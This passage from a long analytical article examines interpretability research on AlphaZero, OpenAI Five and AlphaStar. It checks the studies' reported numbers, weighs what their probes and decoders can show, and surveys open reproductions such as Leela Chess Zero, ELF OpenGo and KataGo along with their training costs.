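Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control the size of the change. The shift could increase how often the network's preferred move solved the puzzle, and vectors that had done better in the first check helped more. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because the researchers changed the activations and the moves changed in the predicted direction. However, the experiment used themes that humans had labelled, so it doesn't show whether the newly discovered vectors influence AlphaZero's play in the same way.

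### The two filters

The search for new concepts started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. Each vector derived from these positions has thousands of adjustable numbers but must satisfy far fewer inequalities, so many vectors will fit a position by accident. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that some or many of their candidates described known ideas or applied to only one position.

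The first filter was teachability, the test described earlier of whether training on a concept helps an earlier checkpoint, the student. The examples were positions whose search lines satisfied the concept's inequalities. It removed 97.6% of the candidates.

To test whether a student had learned the concept or just become better at chess, DeepMind's researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students who studied a concept improved more than this control group on unseen examples of the concept, but also on random positions. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the concept positions being better study material in general.

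The second filter was novelty. The researchers extracted a set of basic directions $\mathbf{u}_i^{a}$ from the activations for AlphaZero's games, and another set $\mathbf{u}_i^{h}$ from those for human games. They then compared how well $k$ directions from each set could reconstruct the concept:

$$\min_{\boldsymbol{\beta}}\Bigl\lVert\mathbf{v}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i\mathbf{u}_i^{h}\Bigr\rVert^2-\min_{\boldsymbol{\gamma}}\Bigl\lVert\mathbf{v}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i\mathbf{u}_i^{a}\Bigr\rVert^2.$$

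A positive result means AlphaZero's games give the better reconstruction. The researchers kept a concept only if the result was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the candidates that passed the first filter. About 1.7% of the original candidates passed both filters.

A concept counts as novel here if it fits AlphaZero's games better than grandmasters' games, with both sets of games represented by AlphaZero's own network. Grandmasters may already know such a concept well but rarely get the chance to play it, or avoid it because it's too risky against a human opponent.

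### Teaching four grandmasters

The participants were Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Vladimir Kramnik, who had co-authored the earlier study. Each first solved a set of puzzles covering three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

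| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. The final 15 may be a misprint for 16, because Schut and colleagues give this player's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 out of 16.

Performance rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The paper reports a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, these changes, which add up to 11 extra puzzles, must give a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would then be less than three standard errors above zero, instead of seven. This would make the result far less secure, even before considering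 how few people took part.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, inviting Black to attack it by moving a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn on h6 weakens Black's king, and in one line this lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The grandmaster called the move "clever". They had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying AlphaZero's calculations, and solved two of four afterwards.

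It's less clear that the players had learned one particular concept. Another puzzle in the same group involves a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn advance in front of White's own king, and Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be obvious what the examples have in common. They say a participant may instead have been primed to look for unnatural-looking moves in general, but they think this is less likely with players who routinely search for such moves anyway.

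The study had no control group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, as some of the student networks did, before taking the same final test. Without one, the grandmasters' gains could also come from practice or from easier puzzles in the final round, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

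Another problem is that the study used AlphaZero's moves as the answer key. A grandmaster who chose an equally good alternative got no credit, and one who had learned to imitate AlphaZero's style could score higher without playing better. In the final round, participants often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, which Schut and colleagues suggest may be due to overthinking. Some of those players may instead have understood the idea and rejected it for sound reasons. A strong independent engine could measure how much worse each chosen move is than the best one, which would help distinguish better chess from closer agreement with AlphaZero.

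## Which of the AlphaZero findings outsiders can check

Anyone with a strong chess engine can make that comparison, because Schut and colleagues published the puzzles. Testing whether the concepts behind the puzzles are new requires AlphaZero's activations, which nobody outside DeepMind has. The two studies' other findings also differ in whether checking them requires the activations. How much an outsider can check also depends on the kind of error they are looking for.

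### Four ways to check a finding

An outsider might recompute a result from shared data, rerun the analysis on the same network, retrain the network from the published recipe, or repeat the study on a different network.

Recomputing catches slips in arithmetic and reporting. In their preprint, Schut and colleagues say that a player rated 75 Elo points above an opponent should score 0.68 points per game, counting a draw as half a point. The standard formula for the expected score $p$ with a rating lead of $D$ is

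$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}.$$

The reported gap between the two versions of AlphaZero whose disagreements supplied positions for the concept search is 75 Elo points. A lead of that size gives an expected score of 0.61, while the reported score of 0.68 would need a lead of 131 points. At least one of the two reported numbers is wrong, though the mistake hardly affects the study's conclusions.

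McGrath and colleagues report 100 games between AlphaZero's 64,000-step and 128,000-step networks but list only 80 results. By the same formula, the later network's lead would be about 263 points if it won all 20 missing games, 164 if it drew them all, 85 if it lost them all, and 215 if only 80 games were played. In the separate test with tactical and quiet openings, the later network gained 152 and 123 points, so missing draws fit best, though only the games could confirm this. The method seems sound, because for the previous pair of networks it gives a lead of 363 points, close to the 365 and 343 from the separate test.

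Recomputing also supports the guess that the fourth grandmaster had 16 final puzzles, not 15. The preprint gives this player a final score of 44%, or 7 of 16, and a total of 48 puzzles, which fits three rounds of 16. The second round repeated the first round's puzzles, so the player probably saw 32 different ones.

Rerunning the analysis catches mistakes that leave the reported numbers consistent with each other. If the program that labels positions had confused the two sides when deciding whose queen is under attack, all the numbers in the paper could still be consistent, and only someone who ran new probes with correct labels would notice the error.

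McGrath and colleagues may also have overestimated how well their probes handle new positions. After removing duplicates, they sampled the training and test positions at random from the same 100,000 games. The 100,000 training positions averaged about one per game, so many test positions must come from games that were also used in training. Two positions from one game often share a pawn structure, which could raise the probes' test scores. The effect is probably small, because probes on the untrained network were tested with the same overlap and still scored poorly on many concepts. An outsider with the activations could measure the effect by putting all of each game's positions in either the training set or the test set and fitting the probes again.

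Retraining shows which findings depend on chance in a single training run, such as AlphaZero's preferred reply to the Ruy Lopez. If a new network never reaches the original's strength, the training recipe may be incomplete. McGrath and colleagues give a detailed recipe in their preprint, including that the program runs 800 simulations for every move in self-play. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, starts at 0.2 and falls tenfold at four points in training.

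The amount of computation training requires is the main obstacle. Each of the million training steps used 4,096 positions, and the researchers took at most 30 positions from each game. If training used each position only once, it needed at least 137 million games.

Repeating the study on another network can show whether a finding depends on something peculiar to AlphaZero, but the result can be hard to interpret. If a probe for king safety fails on the second network, the original finding may be wrong or the two networks may simply differ. If it succeeds, the original score could still have come from a faulty program, since a network may well represent king safety even if the program measured it badly.

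### What the two studies shared

McGrath and colleagues share only the opening trees and factor maps from their 2022 article. In its data statement, they call sharing AlphaZero's code, weights or "generated representation data" (activations) "technically infeasible at present", but don't explain why.

File size can't be the reason for withholding the weights. The main part of the network has 20 layers with two convolutions each, and every convolution has 256 filters that each read 256 numbers from a 3×3 block of squares. That makes

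$$40 \times 3 \times 3 \times 256 \times 256 = 23{,}592{,}960$$

weights. The input and output parts bring the total to about 24 million, which takes up less than 100 megabytes at four bytes each. Training saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so a full run of a million steps produced about 1,000 of them. All of their weights together would fill about 96 gigabytes.

The activations for 100,000 positions at a single checkpoint take up 131 gigabytes, more than the weights from the entire training run. Sharing activations for many checkpoints would be a burden, but outsiders with the weights could compute them themselves.

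Code may be harder to release than weights. If AlphaZero's code depends on DeepMind's internal software or on particular hardware, it might not run elsewhere without a lot of rewriting. Outsiders could still use the weights in principle, by writing a new program for the published architecture and loading the weights into it. That program would have to match the original in every detail, including the order in which the network receives its inputs. Such dependencies might explain the word "infeasible", but the researchers don't say so.

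Schut and colleagues give different grounds in 2025, calling AlphaZero's codebase and games "proprietary". They also withhold each grandmaster's answers to protect the players' privacy. Their statement doesn't mention the weights or the earlier claim that sharing them is infeasible.

### The main claims, one by one

In the table below, a claim is checkable if an outsider could discover that it's false using published data and public tools. It is partly checkable if they could test only some of it, and uncheckable, though possibly true, if any real test needs something DeepMind has not released.

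| Study | Claim | Verdict | What an outsider can or can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Probes can read many human concepts from AlphaZero's activations | Uncheckable | Can recompute Stockfish's labels, but can't train the probes |
| 2022 | The value output came to reflect conventional piece values | Uncheckable | Can't obtain the network's values for a large set of positions |
| 2022 | The largest probe errors point to look-ahead | Partly checkable | Can examine the printed positions, but can't recompute the errors |
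| 2022 | AlphaZero's openings narrowed while human openings broadened | Partly checkable | Can compare the opening trees with human games, but can't regenerate the trees |
| 2022 | AlphaZero learned material before king safety, in Kramnik's judgement | Uncheckable | Can't study the games between checkpoints |
| 2022 | Some factors follow recognisable chess moves | Partly checkable | Can inspect the published maps, but can't make maps for new positions |
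| 2025 | AlphaZero's games cover more directions than grandmasters' games | Uncheckable | Can't obtain the activations or AlphaZero's games |
| 2025 | Shifting activations toward a theme helps AlphaZero solve puzzles on it | Uncheckable | Can't run the network with altered activations |
| 2025 | An earlier checkpoint can learn the new concepts | Uncheckable | Can't train the checkpoint |
| 2025 | The concepts fit AlphaZero's games better than human games | Uncheckable | Can't recompute the novelty scores |
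| 2025 | AlphaZero's puzzle solutions are strong moves | Checkable | Can test every solution with open engines |
| 2025 | Four grandmasters improved after studying the solutions | Partly checkable | Can recheck the totals and test other players, but can't see individual answers |

Outsiders can test some specific claims in the puzzle solutions. In the position where AlphaZero provokes a pawn to h6 and later gives up its queen, Schut and colleagues say that White stands better with the pawn on h6 and would be lost without it. An engine can evaluate both positions. In another puzzle, they describe moving the queen back to c1 as the only plan that keeps White's advantage, so one equally good alternative would refute that claim.

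In a third puzzle, a grandmaster considered AlphaZero's move, pawn to a4, but rejected it because Black could answer with rook to c5 and try to stay ahead in material. In AlphaZero's analysis, as Schut and colleagues report it, White keeps pushing the pawn and the rook ends up badly placed. A long search by two or three independent engines would give a good idea of who was right. If the engines favored the grandmaster's answer, Schut and colleagues would have marked a sound answer as wrong. Such a search can test only the moves, not whether the puzzles in a group share one concept or whether that concept is new to humans.

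For the look-ahead claim, an outsider can set up the positions McGrath and colleagues printed, confirm that White can take Black's queen, and run Stockfish 8 to get its score. This would catch a misdescribed position. But an outsider can't confirm that the probe made its largest errors on these positions, which is the step that connects the positions to AlphaZero.

The count of directions is one finding that needs rerunning. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 412 more directions than the grandmasters' games, a difference of about 5%. Computers store activations with limited precision, so a direction with no real variation can still show a tiny amount. Counting the directions therefore requires choosing a cutoff below which variation is treated as zero. Outsiders would need the activations to test whether the difference survives other cutoffs and fresh samples of games.

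The results on teaching earlier checkpoints are also hard to check. The preprint compares the student's progress after 50 passes through a small set of examples to 10,000 to 100,000 steps of self-play, but the journal article gives an upper figure of 250,000. Schut and colleagues may have improved the analysis or added concepts between the two versions, but outsiders can't repeat the training to see which range is more accurate.

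The grandmaster experiment is easier to extend than to verify. Outsiders can't calculate the exact standard error because that requires the change in score for each concept, and those figures were withheld for privacy. However, another team could give the same puzzles to new players who haven't seen the published solutions, and include the control group that the original lacked.

### The complaint that nobody can reproduce the results

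In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023), Hammersborg and Strümke, computer scientists from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, call the results of the 2022 study "fundamentally non-reproducible for other researchers". They object that the study relies on a network that isn't public, and that the computing power needed to train a similar one makes the problem worse. They also point out that other researchers can't try new methods on AlphaZero.

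Both studies passed peer review at a major journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Reviewers can spot weak reasoning or a missing control, but they usually work from the written paper and don't repeat the experiments. The match with only 80 results and the implausibly small standard error were both published. If reviewers missed errors that readers can find with a calculator, their approval is weak evidence that the code is correct.

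McGrath and colleagues repeated the probes on a second training run and fitted the piece values on networks from three different random starts. The main patterns are therefore unlikely to be accidents of one network. But the same team did all of this work, presumably with much the same code, so a programming mistake could have affected every run in the same way.

The complaint that the study is "non-reproducible" is accurate for the probe scores, which are the study's central result, but too sweeping for the study as a whole. Outsiders can use the published trees to check the account of AlphaZero's openings.

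The published methods matter most, because they let other people run the same kind of study on other networks. Hammersborg and Strümke did this with networks from Leela Chess Zero and reported similar results. They describe their way of setting the penalty on the probe's weights as identical to DeepMind's, but they tried values of 0.01 and 0.001, whereas McGrath and colleagues list 0.01 and 0.1 for yes-or-no concepts. A weaker penalty lets a probe use more activations, which may raise its score. The agreement between the two studies still makes it less likely that the general pattern came from a bug in DeepMind's code, though it can't confirm any particular score for AlphaZero.

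## Plans in OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, studied by their developers

OpenAI Five chose an action about 7.5 times a second, but its heroes could spend a minute or more on a joint attack against an enemy building. If the network planned these attacks, it had to retain the plan from one action to the next, most likely in the memory of its LSTM. Each hero's copy of the network updated the LSTM's 4,096 units at every step.

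In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) looked for plans in that memory. All three had helped develop and train OpenAI Five, so they could work with its weights, checkpoints and training system.

### Decoding future events from the memory

The researchers trained small neural networks, which they call hidden state decoders, to use the LSTM's memory at one moment to predict what would happen later. Some decoders predicted events, such as a hero reaching part of the map, the team destroying a tower or the enemy destroying one of the team's buildings. Others predicted future gold, or rewards for kills and penalties for deaths.

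A decoder is a kind of probe trained to predict something that happens later in the game. It has several layers, while DeepMind's chess probes had one, so it can do more computation of its own. Its predictions could come from a plan stored in the memory, or from a forecast the decoder computes using facts about the present.

For an event, let $x_t$ be 1 at the step where the event happens and 0 otherwise. The label is

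$$y_t = \max(\gamma\,y_{t+1},\; x_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is slightly less than 1. The label is 1 at the event and shrinks by the factor $\gamma$ with every step further back, so $T$ steps before the event it equals $\gamma^T$. For rewards, which can come many times, the label is a running sum, $y_t = \gamma\,y_{t+1} + x_t$.

OpenAI's training system complicated this because it processed games in slices of 256 steps, or 34 seconds, without waiting for a game to finish. A slice would not include a tower falling a minute later, so the researchers used the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice in place of the missing future.

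If a tower falls 450 steps (60 seconds) after a 256-step slice begins, the slice ends 194 steps before the fall. At that point a well-trained decoder should output about 0.81. Discounting that value over the 256 steps gives 0.61 at the start of the slice, which is the label the full game would have supplied. Early in training the decoder's value at the boundary is wrong, but it improves as information about real events passes back from slice to slice.

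Berner and colleagues describe the same kind of decoder in an appendix to the main Dota 2 paper. The decoders for buildings were trained on the LSTM's memory without changing the LSTM, so that training did not put the information there. "For historical reasons", training the decoder for the probability of winning did also adjust the LSTM, with a very small weight.

### The time scale

Raiman and colleagues set $\gamma$ to $1 - 1/900$. Each step lasts about 0.133 seconds, so the time over which the label decays is

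$$\frac{0.133}{1-\gamma} = 0.133 \times 900 \approx 120 \text{ seconds}.$$

This matches the two-minute horizon that Berner and colleagues give. (Raiman and colleagues also print $\gamma$ as roughly 0.998, which would mean only 67 seconds, but $1 - 1/900$ is closer to 0.999.)

| Time before the event | Steps | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 225 | 0.78 |
| 60 seconds | 450 | 0.61 |
| 90 seconds | 675 | 0.47 |
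| 2 minutes | 900 | 0.37 |
| 5 minutes | 2,250 | 0.08 |
| 14 minutes | 6,300 | 0.001 |

An attack that is certain to succeed in five minutes has nearly the same label as one that will never happen, so the decoders were poorly suited to finding long plans. OpenAI Five could still benefit from making such plans, because by the end of its training its own rewards decayed over 14 minutes.

The output also mixes how soon an event will happen with how likely it is. If an event has probability $p$ of happening in $T$ seconds, and otherwise won't happen at all, the best prediction is about $p\,e^{-T/120}$. A certain event 90 seconds away and an event with a 60% chance of happening in 30 seconds both give 0.47. The researchers used a threshold $\tau$ to turn this output into a yes or no. Even for a certain event, the best prediction passes the threshold at most $120\ln(1/\tau)$ seconds in advance,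 which is 83 seconds for a threshold of 0.5 and 144 seconds for 0.3. They don't report the threshold, so it's unclear how much it determined the longest warnings they found.

### What the decoders predicted

Raiman and colleagues chose the threshold on 4,000 self-play games and tested the decoders on 1,000 others. They measured recall, the share of real events that the decoder predicted, and the F1 score, which also accounts for false alarms. A new version of the weights was published every 32 training steps. Predictions of the team's own objectives were best at about version 10,000, while predictions of the enemy's objectives kept improving until the end, at version 56,000.

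Longer training also made correct predictions possible earlier. The researchers conclude that OpenAI Five planned objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead, though their abstract gives a longer span, "minutes". They measured the earliest correct prediction of each event, which favours long lead times because a decoder that often switches to "yes" without good reason will sometimes do so a minute before a tower happens to fall. The F1 score accounts for false alarms overall, but the paper doesn't show how common they were at each lead time.

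The version numbers probably belong to a different agent from the one that beat OG. Berner and colleagues identify versions 0 to 56,000 as Rerun in a matching graph of win probabilities. OpenAI trained Rerun from scratch after the match, using the final form of the game and the network. The training took two months, and Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

The early peak at version 10,000 is puzzling because Rerun became far stronger afterward. Between versions 15,000 and 54,000 its rating rose from 210 to 258, on a scale where a lead of about 8 points means winning 80% of games, but its own attacks became no easier to predict. Perhaps better opponents forced it to change its plans more often, or perhaps the decoders measured something other than planning. Raiman and colleagues don't offer an explanation.

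In the first game of the OG match, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team had almost destroyed them. By then the predictions included towers inside the enemy base, which the team attacked 29 seconds later. In the second game, a hero came to defend a tower that the decoders had marked as a target, and the decoders stopped predicting that the attack would continue.

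Berner and colleagues looked at each hero separately. When one or two heroes were missing from a predicted attack, the replay showed that they were busy elsewhere. In one case, the predictions that two heroes would help destroy a tower rose as they attacked it, then dropped to zero when the enemy chased them away. Computer-controlled troops on their side destroyed the tower half a minute later. The decoder had evidently learned to predict whether the heroes would help destroy the tower separately from whether it would fall.

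These are selected moments from two games. OpenAI published the replays along with videos that show the predictions, so outsiders could count how many of the predicted attacks took place within a minute. Without the weights, outsiders couldn't do the same for other games.

Raiman and colleagues also studied how the network represented items, actions and other parts of the game. The network learned a list of numbers for each, and the researchers compared pairs of lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Pairs known to have similar uses in Dota 2 became much more similar during training, while the average over all pairs stayed near 0.03. This is decent evidence that the network learned what items do, but it is little evidence about plans.

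### From predictable to planned

A plan representation consists of activations that encode what an agent intends to do and that change its behaviour when someone alters them. The decoders can provide evidence only that the activations encode intentions, and even that evidence has another possible explanation. If five healthy heroes are walking toward a damaged tower with no defenders nearby, a spectator can predict that it will fall. Similarly, the memory may encode only the current situation, from which the decoder predicts what usually follows.

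OpenAI Five's memory can't contain the enemy's plans, except as a guess based on what the team has seen. Decoders still predicted the enemy's attacks from that memory, and their predictions improved throughout training, which shows that forecasts based on such guesses are possible. Predicting the team's own attacks could work the same way.

The win probabilities also suggest this. Rerun never played against OG, but when the researchers ran its network on a recording of the first game, its predictions came to resemble those of the agent that had played. Researchers could run the same test on attacks on towers. If Rerun's memory predicted OpenAI Five's targets as well as OpenAI Five's own memory did, there would be little reason to think the decoders were reading the player's intentions. But similar training might have led both agents to form the same plan, so the test would be more informative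 in positions where their choices differ.

Neither Raiman and colleagues' paper nor the appendix includes the most obvious control, an equally large decoder trained on the network's raw input. The comparison between early and late versions helps a little, because it shows that training made future events easier to read from the memory. But future events would also become easier to read if the memory just described the present better.

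Such a control would need recent as well as current observations, since the memory may contain information about an enemy now out of sight. Even then, it would show only how much of the future is easy to predict without the memory. The network computes its memory from its observations, so a powerful enough decoder could reconstruct any plan from the full history of those observations.

Activation patching would be much more convincing. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) counts a systematic change in output after such an intervention as strong evidence that a network uses an internal representation. For OpenAI Five, a researcher could find two similar moments when the heroes have gathered in the middle of the map, but the decoders predict an attack on the top tower in the first and the bottom tower in the second. They could then copy the memory from the first moment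 into the second. If the heroes then went to the top tower, the memory would be directing the attack. Since each hero has its own memory, the researcher could also change just one and see whether that hero leaves the group.

Neither study reports an experiment of this kind, but researchers have since run causal tests on agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses linear probes to read these agents' future moves.

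Two of the predictions influenced OpenAI Five's games, but through ordinary code outside the network. One was how each hero's wealth would rank within the team at the end of the game, which a script used to decide who should buy shared items. A hero with a low predicted rank then had to spend its gold on the team, which may have helped the prediction come true. The other was the win probability, which Berner and colleagues calculated for all 4,900,896 possible line-ups of two teams. A drafting program used the results to choose heroes. After OG's first pick, OpenAI Five's predicted chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1%. None of this shows that the network itself used these predictions to choose its actions.

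The evidence makes planning plausible. If OpenAI Five planned its attacks, accurate predictions a minute ahead would be expected, and the sudden revisions when a defender appeared fit that explanation well. They also fit a network that constantly reassesses the situation without planning, and the published tests don't show which explanation is right.

### What DeepMind published about AlphaStar

AlphaStar also has an LSTM, so the same experiment would have made sense there. In January 2019, DeepMind published a much more limited look at the agent, an animation of its second game against the professional player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. The animation shows the network's input, its activations, some of the candidate actions and the predicted result. The activations change as the game goes on, but DeepMind didn't say what any of them represent.

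In their later paper, Vinyals and colleagues test many parts of AlphaStar by removing them and measuring how much weaker the agent becomes. They also track which units the agents built as training progressed. These experiments explain what made AlphaStar strong, but none examines its activations.

AlphaStar contains one explicit plan, which DeepMind supplied from outside. During training, the network often received a summary, called $z$, of a strategy from a human game. $z$ listed the first 20 buildings and units, and the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. The agent could earn extra reward for following it. In a simplified version of the training, adding $z$ raised the agent's rating from 1,400 to 1,540. DeepMind also trained agents with $z$ fixed to chosen strategies, such as an early attack with cannons.

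This would give researchers a plan whose content they know, which they lacked with OpenAI Five. They could give the same network two different strategies at the start of identical games, find the activations that differ, and swap them to see whether the agent switches to the other strategy. AlphaStar received no such summary in its ranked online matches, so any plan it followed there did not come from one. Researchers could use a decoder that worked on the known strategies to look for these unknown plans. DeepMind reported no experiment like this, and outsiders can't run it without the weights.

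Outsiders have had to judge AlphaStar from its play. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (2023) compares it with an agent built on a language model, and describes a game in which AlphaStar failed to build defences before enemy flying units called Oracles raided its base. The paper concludes that AlphaStar couldn't anticipate the threat. But the network might have predicted the raid and still spent its resources elsewhere. A decoder that predicts Oracle attacks from the network's activations could help show whether AlphaStar failed to predict the raid or predicted it and made a poor decision.

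### Open agents for StarCraft II and Dota 2

Researchers can try these methods without AlphaStar by using a substitute, the most promising of which is DI-star, from the Chinese company SenseTime. SenseTime says DI-star reached the level of professional players after five weeks of training and has been open-sourced. Its installation instructions, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, include a section on playing against a pretrained agent.

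*TStarBot-X* (2020), from Tencent, also announces the release of its trained weights. Its developers found that a faithful copy of AlphaStar's method failed with far less computing power, so they added their own techniques, which made the agent usable but a less exact stand-in for AlphaStar. *mini AlphaStar* is a smaller reproduction that provides the final model from its reinforcement learning.

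AlphaStar Unplugged, DeepMind's later imitation agent, is less suitable for repeating the OpenAI study, because most of the results Mathieu and colleagues report come from networks without memory. Researchers could still apply a decoder to such a network's other activations, but the network would have to compute any plan anew from each observation, so they couldn't study how a plan persists in memory.

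Studies of the internals of any of these agents are hard to find. An arXiv search finds, at best, comparisons of behaviour like the one with the language-model agent. The StarCraft entries in *‘AlphaStar’ directory*, a reading list on gwern.net, include papers on training methods and benchmarks but no evident study of activations. A thesis or blog post could easily be missing from both sources, so this is only modest evidence that nobody has studied the agents' internals. If nobody has, then releasing the weights wasn't enough to get people to do it.

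Rerun indicates how much computing power it would take to build a Dota 2 substitute similar in strength to OpenAI Five. Training Rerun took about a fifth of the computation used to train OpenAI Five, because its developers already had the finished code and settings. It still used 1,024 graphics processors, half to train the network and half to run it, and 51,200 ordinary processors to play the games.

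## What counts as an open reproduction

Few researchers could afford to train another Rerun, but several groups have rebuilt AlphaZero or its Go-playing predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, from DeepMind's papers. Some of these rebuilt systems are proprietary. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) lists FineArt and Golaxy among them, and outsiders cannot probe either one, just as they cannot probe AlphaZero. A rebuilt system counts as an open reproduction only if its builders release the trained weights.

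### Degrees of closeness

The closest reproductions retrain the original architecture with the original training method. Tian and colleagues at Facebook built ELF OpenGo, a Go network the same size as AlphaZero's (20 blocks with 256 filters) that learns from the same loop of search and self-play. It isn't an exact copy, because DeepMind's papers left out some settings. Tian and colleagues had to choose their own value for the constant that controls how much the search explores. They also followed AlphaGo Zero in how many recent games to train on and in running 1,600 simulations per move, twice AlphaZero's number.

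Other builders keep most of the recipe but change the network. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, whose network has extra layers that summarise the whole board and pass the summary back to every point on it. Wu also trained the network to predict the final score and which player will own each point. Because KataGo was explicitly trained to predict ownership, finding territory in its activations with a probe provides little evidence about whether AlphaZero represents territory too.

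A third option is to use a smaller system for the same game. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a chess network with 6.3 million weights, about a quarter as many as AlphaZero's.

The loosest reproductions play the same game at a similar or higher level but learn it in a different way. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Leela-CF, a chess network with 191 million weights that learned by imitating stored games, which an earlier Leela network had played with the help of search.

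Two networks with the same architecture can perform differently if they were trained differently. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) compares two such networks, T2 and T80, on chess puzzles. Reinforcement learning made T80's policy considerably better than T2's at the hardest puzzles.

### Programs trained on volunteers' computers

Gian-Carlo Pascutto created Leela Zero, an open version of AlphaGo Zero, in 2017. In the project's documentation, which Ecosyste.ms' *alignmentresearch/leela-zero* reproduces, the developers call it "a fairly faithful reimplementation" of the published system. They note that the user still needs the network weights, which the code repository doesn't contain. They estimated that recomputing AlphaGo Zero's weights would take about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware.

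Volunteers shared the work by running a program that played games on their own graphics cards and uploaded each result to a central server. Self-play suits this approach because each game is independent of the others, and it also requires most of the computation. Monroe and colleagues note that generating training games typically takes hundreds of network evaluations per position.

Leela Zero's developers made one small correction to DeepMind's design. AlphaGo Zero's input includes a grid filled with ones if Black is to move and zeros if White is. The network treats everything beyond the board as zeros, so the edge stands out in this grid only when Black is to move. Leela Zero adds a second grid, filled with ones when White is to move. Hardly anyone would notice the change in play, but it could affect how the early layers detect the edge.

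Leela Chess Zero grew out of Leela Zero in early 2018. Gary Linscott, who co-wrote Stockfish, told the story to the chess writer Albert Silver in *Leela Chess Zero* (2018). Linscott and a colleague had first tried a small version in Python, but they couldn't generate nearly enough games. Another programmer then posted a prototype that added chess to Leela Zero. It didn't work, so Linscott fixed it, wrote the software for the server and the volunteers, and announced the project on a chess programming forum.

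By late April the volunteers had played 8.2 million games, compared with the 44 million that Linscott recalled from DeepMind's paper. Their network was smaller than AlphaZero's, with 10 blocks of 128 filters. Linscott said the paper "doesn't really reveal all the little details". For instance, it left out how many layers the policy output needed for chess, which turned out to be critical.

Albert Silver's tests suggest that a network's playing strength reveals little about what it has learned. He gave 100 easy tactical puzzles to Leela and to Firefly, a fairly weak conventional engine. Firefly solved 94 and Leela 41, but Leela then won their match 10–0.

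### The cost of training and the other Go programs

Tian and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the computation AlphaZero needed was out of reach for most of the research community. The table gives the size of several training runs in GPU-years or TPU-years, each meaning one chip running for a year. GPUs and TPUs differ in speed, so the totals are only roughly comparable.

| System | Game | Chips | Length of run | Total |
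|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Go | 5,000 TPUs | Several days | 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | Go | 2,000 GPUs | 13–14 days to the final network | 74 GPU-years |
| Minigo | Go | 800 TPUs | 10 days | 22 TPU-years |
| KataGo (first main run) | Go | About 27 GPUs | 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years |
| Braun's network | Chess | 8 GPUs | 2.5 days | 0.05 GPU-years |

At a hypothetical price of one dollar per GPU-hour, ELF OpenGo's 74 GPU-years would cost about $650,000. That pays for one run that works the first time. A study of how much a finding depends on the random starting weights would need several runs. Facebook could pay for this itself, and Leela's volunteers shared the computing. An academic group would have had to spend a large grant on reproducing a system that DeepMind had already built.

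In *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*, Tian and Zitnick (2018) hoped that releasing the Go program's code and models would inspire new research. The later ELF OpenGo paper argues that without DeepMind's code and models, the approach was very difficult, "if not impossible", to reproduce or study. Facebook released the trained networks, the training code and 20 million self-play games.

Even ELF's developers can't reproduce the network that beat four top professionals by 20 games to none. It was an early prototype, and they changed the code while it was training. They did release its weights, and the final network, which they trained more carefully, is about 150 Elo points stronger.

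*Minigo* (2019) focuses mainly on reproducibility and presents its Go program as a case study in repeating a famous result on publicly available cloud hardware. After ten days of training, the program could play evenly against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. On the project's page, the developers describe themselves as independent Go enthusiasts who used some resources from Google and had no affiliation with DeepMind's project.

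Wu wanted to make self-play learning more efficient, and KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computation. Its later networks took far more to train. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), which reports attacks on KataGo, puts their training at more than 15,000 GPU-days, or about 41 GPU-years.

KataGo and Braun's network weaken the claim that academics can't afford such systems. But much of KataGo's reduction in compute comes from changes to the network and its training targets, which also make it less like AlphaZero. Researchers who want to know what AlphaZero's training method produces can't use all of these changes.

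### Smaller networks and smaller boards

Braun's result also shows why a cheap engine can be a poor substitute for an expensive one. With 100,000 simulations per move, his engine reached a rating of 3,251 on a scale based on Stockfish 13. The network alone, playing its policy's preferred move, reached only 1,658, so anyone studying its internals would be studying a much weaker player than the headline rating suggests. Weights from what appears to be the same project are available in Advanced Techniques in Chess Engines' *AlphaZero Chess*, but they are for a provisional 10-block network, while Braun tested a 14-block one.

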